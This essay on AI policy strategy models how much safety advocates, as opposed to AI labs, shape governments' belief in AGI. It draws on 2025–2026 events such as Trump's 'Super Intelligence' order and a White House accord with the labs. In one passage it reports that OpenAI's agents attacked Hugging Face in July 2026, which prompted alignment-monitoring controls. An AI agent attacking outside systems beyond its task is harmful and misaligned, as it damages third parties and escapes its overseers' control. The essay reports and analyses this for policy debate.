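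Even a slight dependence can give advocates more influence on officials through the labs than they have when they speak to officials directly. With these numbers, this happens once d passes about 0.13.

### Where the model goes wrong

The three routes aren't really separate. An official who ignores Altman will often ignore MIRI too, so advocates probably convince fewer of the remaining sceptics than the model implies.

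A more serious problem is that officials often learn what AI can do from people who worry about it. METR, which tests AI models, grew out of alignment research. If its staff stopped speaking out along with the campaigners, c would fall too. A fall from 0.9 to 0.72 would mean that advocacy adds 0.08 even if the labs were completely independent, which is ten times the figure in the table. So the bottom row is reassuring only if officials could learn what AI can do without the safety community's help.

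The model also assumes that advocates can't make an official less likely to believe in AGI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), one of the ideas he rejected was that a single leading model would suddenly advance to AGI. If he came to associate AGI with people he distrusted, advocacy may have made him less likely to believe in it.

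The model also leaves out timing, so a government that notices AGI in 2023 counts the same as one that notices in 2033. A government may also act long after it notices. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the history of nuclear weapons, dates Einstein and Leo Szilárd's letter to President Roosevelt to August 1939 and Roosevelt's approval of the atomic programme to October 1941. An advocate who gets a government to notice AGI two years earlier may speed up its response by less than that.

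The model's largest fault is that it leaves out what the government believes about AGI. A president who thinks AGI is a prize and one who thinks it could kill everyone would both count as convinced.

### The forecasts

The best evidence that d is now low for the labs' forecasts is that officials hostile to the advocates still believe in the AI race. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). A month later, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said effective altruist billionaires had paid for (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026, he was equating calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance (Bove, 2026).

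Sacks wanted to win the AI race even though he rejected part of the AGI narrative, the idea of a sudden takeoff. Ordinary rivalry with China seems to have been enough to motivate him.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In the same remarks he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were telling him to worry. The next day he wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

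Trump's belief in the race seems to have outlasted the labs' encouragement, at least for a few weeks. That doesn't show he would have formed it without them. Altman had stood beside him twenty months earlier to announce Stargate, and lab leaders had been talking to his officials ever since.

Two weeks later Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", Bostrom's word. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name by citing what current systems can do and the "limitless opportunities" they create. Its statement of purpose doesn't mention danger. The newspaper thought the real aim was to improve AI's reputation, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails.

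Officials have also reacted to what particular models can do. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still opens with a refusal to "stifle" innovation with heavy regulation.

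That month, the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. It also described a Commerce Department order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security without elaborating, so we can't be sure what prompted the order. But a government can treat a hacking tool as a strategic asset without any theory of AGI. In the model's terms, c for the United States was probably high by mid-2026, at least for the belief that AI is a powerful weapon.

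The labs' own texts also suggest that their AGI claims don't depend on safety advocates today. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei begins his case to governments by observing that within four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He doesn't need an advocate to supply or confirm that argument.

The labs can also sustain their storytelling themselves. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares public essays by the chief executives of the two leading AGI firms and finds that they differ in style and attitude to risk but share a rhetorical structure. It argues that direct competitors have reasons to sound different, so imitation probably doesn't fully explain the similarity. The two men may have absorbed the same earlier writing about AI. If so, their claims would depend historically on that writing, but they would no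 longer need anyone to keep producing it.

Safety advocates now seem to follow the labs in one respect, their focus on superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces how Altman came to prefer "superintelligence" to "AGI", and how campaigners moved from the 2023 letter asking for a pause to the "Statement on Superintelligence" in late 2025, which asked for a prohibition. By then OpenAI had said it was turning to superintelligence, and Meta had named a laboratory after it. Campaigners had used the word long before, but they made superintelligence the target of their campaign after the companies had begun pursuing it.

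### The warnings

The labs' warnings are harder to judge than their forecasts. The start of Trump's second term is a rough test, because safety advocates lost much of their influence at the White House. OpenAI kept talking to officials about AGI but said much less about danger. Anthropic kept its warnings but put more emphasis on chips and electricity. This suggests that the warnings depended on a receptive audience and the forecasts didn't. It is weaker evidence that the warnings depended on the advocates, who were still talking to people outside the White House.

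The warnings came back in 2026, and safety advocates don't seem to have been the main reason. According to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Over 1,300 employees of the leading labs then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", Amodei published an essay with a very similar title, and the White House accord followed.

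Sacks pointed to legal liability, another reason that has nothing to do with advocates. He told Altman and Amodei to "stop pretending" that they wanted to slow down out of pure altruism, because their companies could face enormous product-liability claims if their systems enabled a damaging cyberattack. He had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering for a year, so he may have been looking for the least flattering motive. But he is right that a company with dangerous software has a selfish reason to be careful with it and to be seen warning people.

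The labs still use the safety community's ideas to explain the danger. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued from public benchmarks and the company's own unpublished data that its progress pointed towards recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to Good and Yudkowsky. Scientific American quotes the company's conclusion that the world should have the option to pause, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. OpenAI had already published similar concerns in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic planned to raise the subject with lawmakers.

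Some of this vocabulary has reached the government. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force, which Trump set up after the accord, has asked his science advisers to examine "model control and accountability" along with cybersecurity and biological risks. The task force has also told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that the accord's signatories would adopt controls to "monitor the alignment of models", so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

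The White House statement uses "alignment" in a narrow sense when it discusses software that goes where it shouldn't. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about a machine that pursues its own goals at everyone's expense. The labs and officials could keep using the narrow sense even if every safety advocate retired, because hacking incidents would keep it relevant.

Without safety advocates, the labs would probably talk less about the wider risks of AI. They would drop extinction first, since Altman already left it out of his 2025 essays and Anthropic's prospectus gives it little space. If Yudkowsky and others weren't accusing the labs of understating the danger, a lab leader who talked only about hacking would sound candid. The claim that nobody should build superintelligence at all would almost vanish from public debate, because the labs have never made it.

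However, the labs' employees could slow this fading. Some of the 1,300 who signed the letter probably came from the safety community, and this thought experiment doesn't silence them. Alignment researchers disagree about how much the community still contributes from inside the labs. Some think belief in AGI is now so common among engineers that a few more worried recruits make little difference. Others think many of those engineers started believing in AGI when it became respectable and rarely think beyond AGI, so people from the safety community still supply most of the ideas about what comes next. If the second view is right, silencing the outside advocates would matter less than an exodus of safety people from the labs.

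My rough guess is that d is about 0.1 for the forecasts and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the warnings. Nobody has measured either, and the second range is wide because Anthropic issues so many of the warnings.

### Judging past advocacy

Low dependence today doesn't excuse what advocates did in 2013. AI's visible abilities would have convinced hardly any government then, so the advocates' situation resembled the top row of the table. The model can't be applied directly to 2013, though, because the labs barely spoke to governments. Advocates mattered mostly by influencing the people who would later speak to governments, which is a question of historical dependence.

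It also doesn't follow that those advocates acted badly. We should judge them by what they could have known, what they achieved and what they hastened. Szilárd, for comparison, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept it secret for six years, and then, fearing a German bomb, helped persuade Roosevelt to take an interest. His fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the programme that fear helped to start went on after the reason for it had disappeared.

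Critics who use the founding of the labs to condemn lobbying today make the opposite mistake. Landau-Taylor expected advocates' lobbying to push the American government into military research. The government has become interested in AI as a weapon, but this happened after the labs had useful models and while its most senior officials were mocking the advocates.

### Whether to publicise AGI now

*AGI Timelines in Governance*, a strategy guide for people working on AI policy, recommended with only 60% confidence that advocates avoid publicising the risk of AGI if they expected it before 2030. Such caution made sense when few officials had heard of AGI, because warnings could attract interest in the technology.

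For an American audience, that reason is now weak. If d = 0.1 and c = 0.9, with a and l still at 0.2 and 0.6, advocacy adds 0.1 × (0.08 + 0.06), or 0.014, to the probability that the government believes AGI is important. The president has already renamed the technology after its most extreme form, so another essay saying that AGI is coming will do little to raise the president's alarm.

Some effective altruists object that attention comes in degrees. Many governments have no AI programme of their own, and most officials, even in Washington, spend little time on the subject. For them c may be closer to 0.5, so publicity could still do some harm. Someone advising a government that has barely considered AGI should therefore be more careful than someone testifying to the Senate. Beijing is less of a concern, since Trump's speeches about beating China must alarm Chinese officials far more than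 anything MIRI publishes.

If repeating the forecast that AGI is imminent does little harm because everyone has heard it, it also does little good. An advocate can't consistently claim that a campaign about the forecast was harmless because the labs would have said the same, and then tell donors that the campaign changed what officials believe.

### What to say

We can apply the same model to the belief that people could lose control of advanced AI. AI's abilities show that it is powerful more clearly than they show that it is dangerous, so c is lower, say 0.5. Officials have a reason to doubt that a company fears its own product, so l might be 0.3. If d is 0.5 and a is still 0.2, advocacy adds 0.5 × (0.14 + 0.15), or 0.145, which is about ten times what it adds to the forecast.

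The ratio depends on invented inputs, and another Hugging Face could raise c quickly. But any plausible numbers give the same ranking, because the labs have more reason to repeat the forecast than the warning. Advocates should therefore spend less time discussing when AGI will arrive and more on what the labs leave out, such as whether anyone can currently control a system much smarter than people.

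One objection is that advocates may still affect whether a government races or restrains itself, even if they don't affect whether it notices AGI. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of noticing AGI whatever advocates do, and their arguments raise the chance that it then chooses restraint from 30% to 40%. Advocates would add nine percentage points to the overall chance of restraint, far more than the 1.4 points they add to belief in the forecast. On this view, the labs' independence is almost irrelevant to whether advocacy is worthwhile.

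This is correct, but the effect could go in either direction. The counterfactual argument is only about whether officials would hear that AGI matters, so it can't reassure an advocate whose message makes those officials race to build it. *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, an opinion article in *Talking Points Memo* about the renaming order, argues that once officials talk about superintelligence as something for America to lead, they stop asking whether to build it and ask how to win. *AGI Hype* similarly argues that people who fear AGI often support stronger regulation, but governments then push safety aside because they see AGI as a strategic asset.

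There is some evidence that public worry can restrain a government. According to Townhall, a majority in one September poll, including a majority of Trump's voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and 63% in another thought it could destroy humanity. Safety advocates probably influenced those opinions, though the summer's hacking must have contributed. Trump dismissed the warnings, but about two weeks later he brought the companies to the White House, where they agreed to an accord that provides for external auditors. Neither he nor House Speaker Mike Johnson gave up on winning the race with China. Johnson wanted the companies to lead on safety because he feared that Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate.

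What advocates say about rivals probably matters more than how alarming they sound. A warning that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the world is also a reason to build it first. Amodei's essay has this problem. In a passage quoted in India TV's *'Whoever wins AI, wins'*, he calls for a slower pace but warns that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". An advocate who isn't selling AI can leave out that argument and explain why a country that wins the race might not control what it has built.
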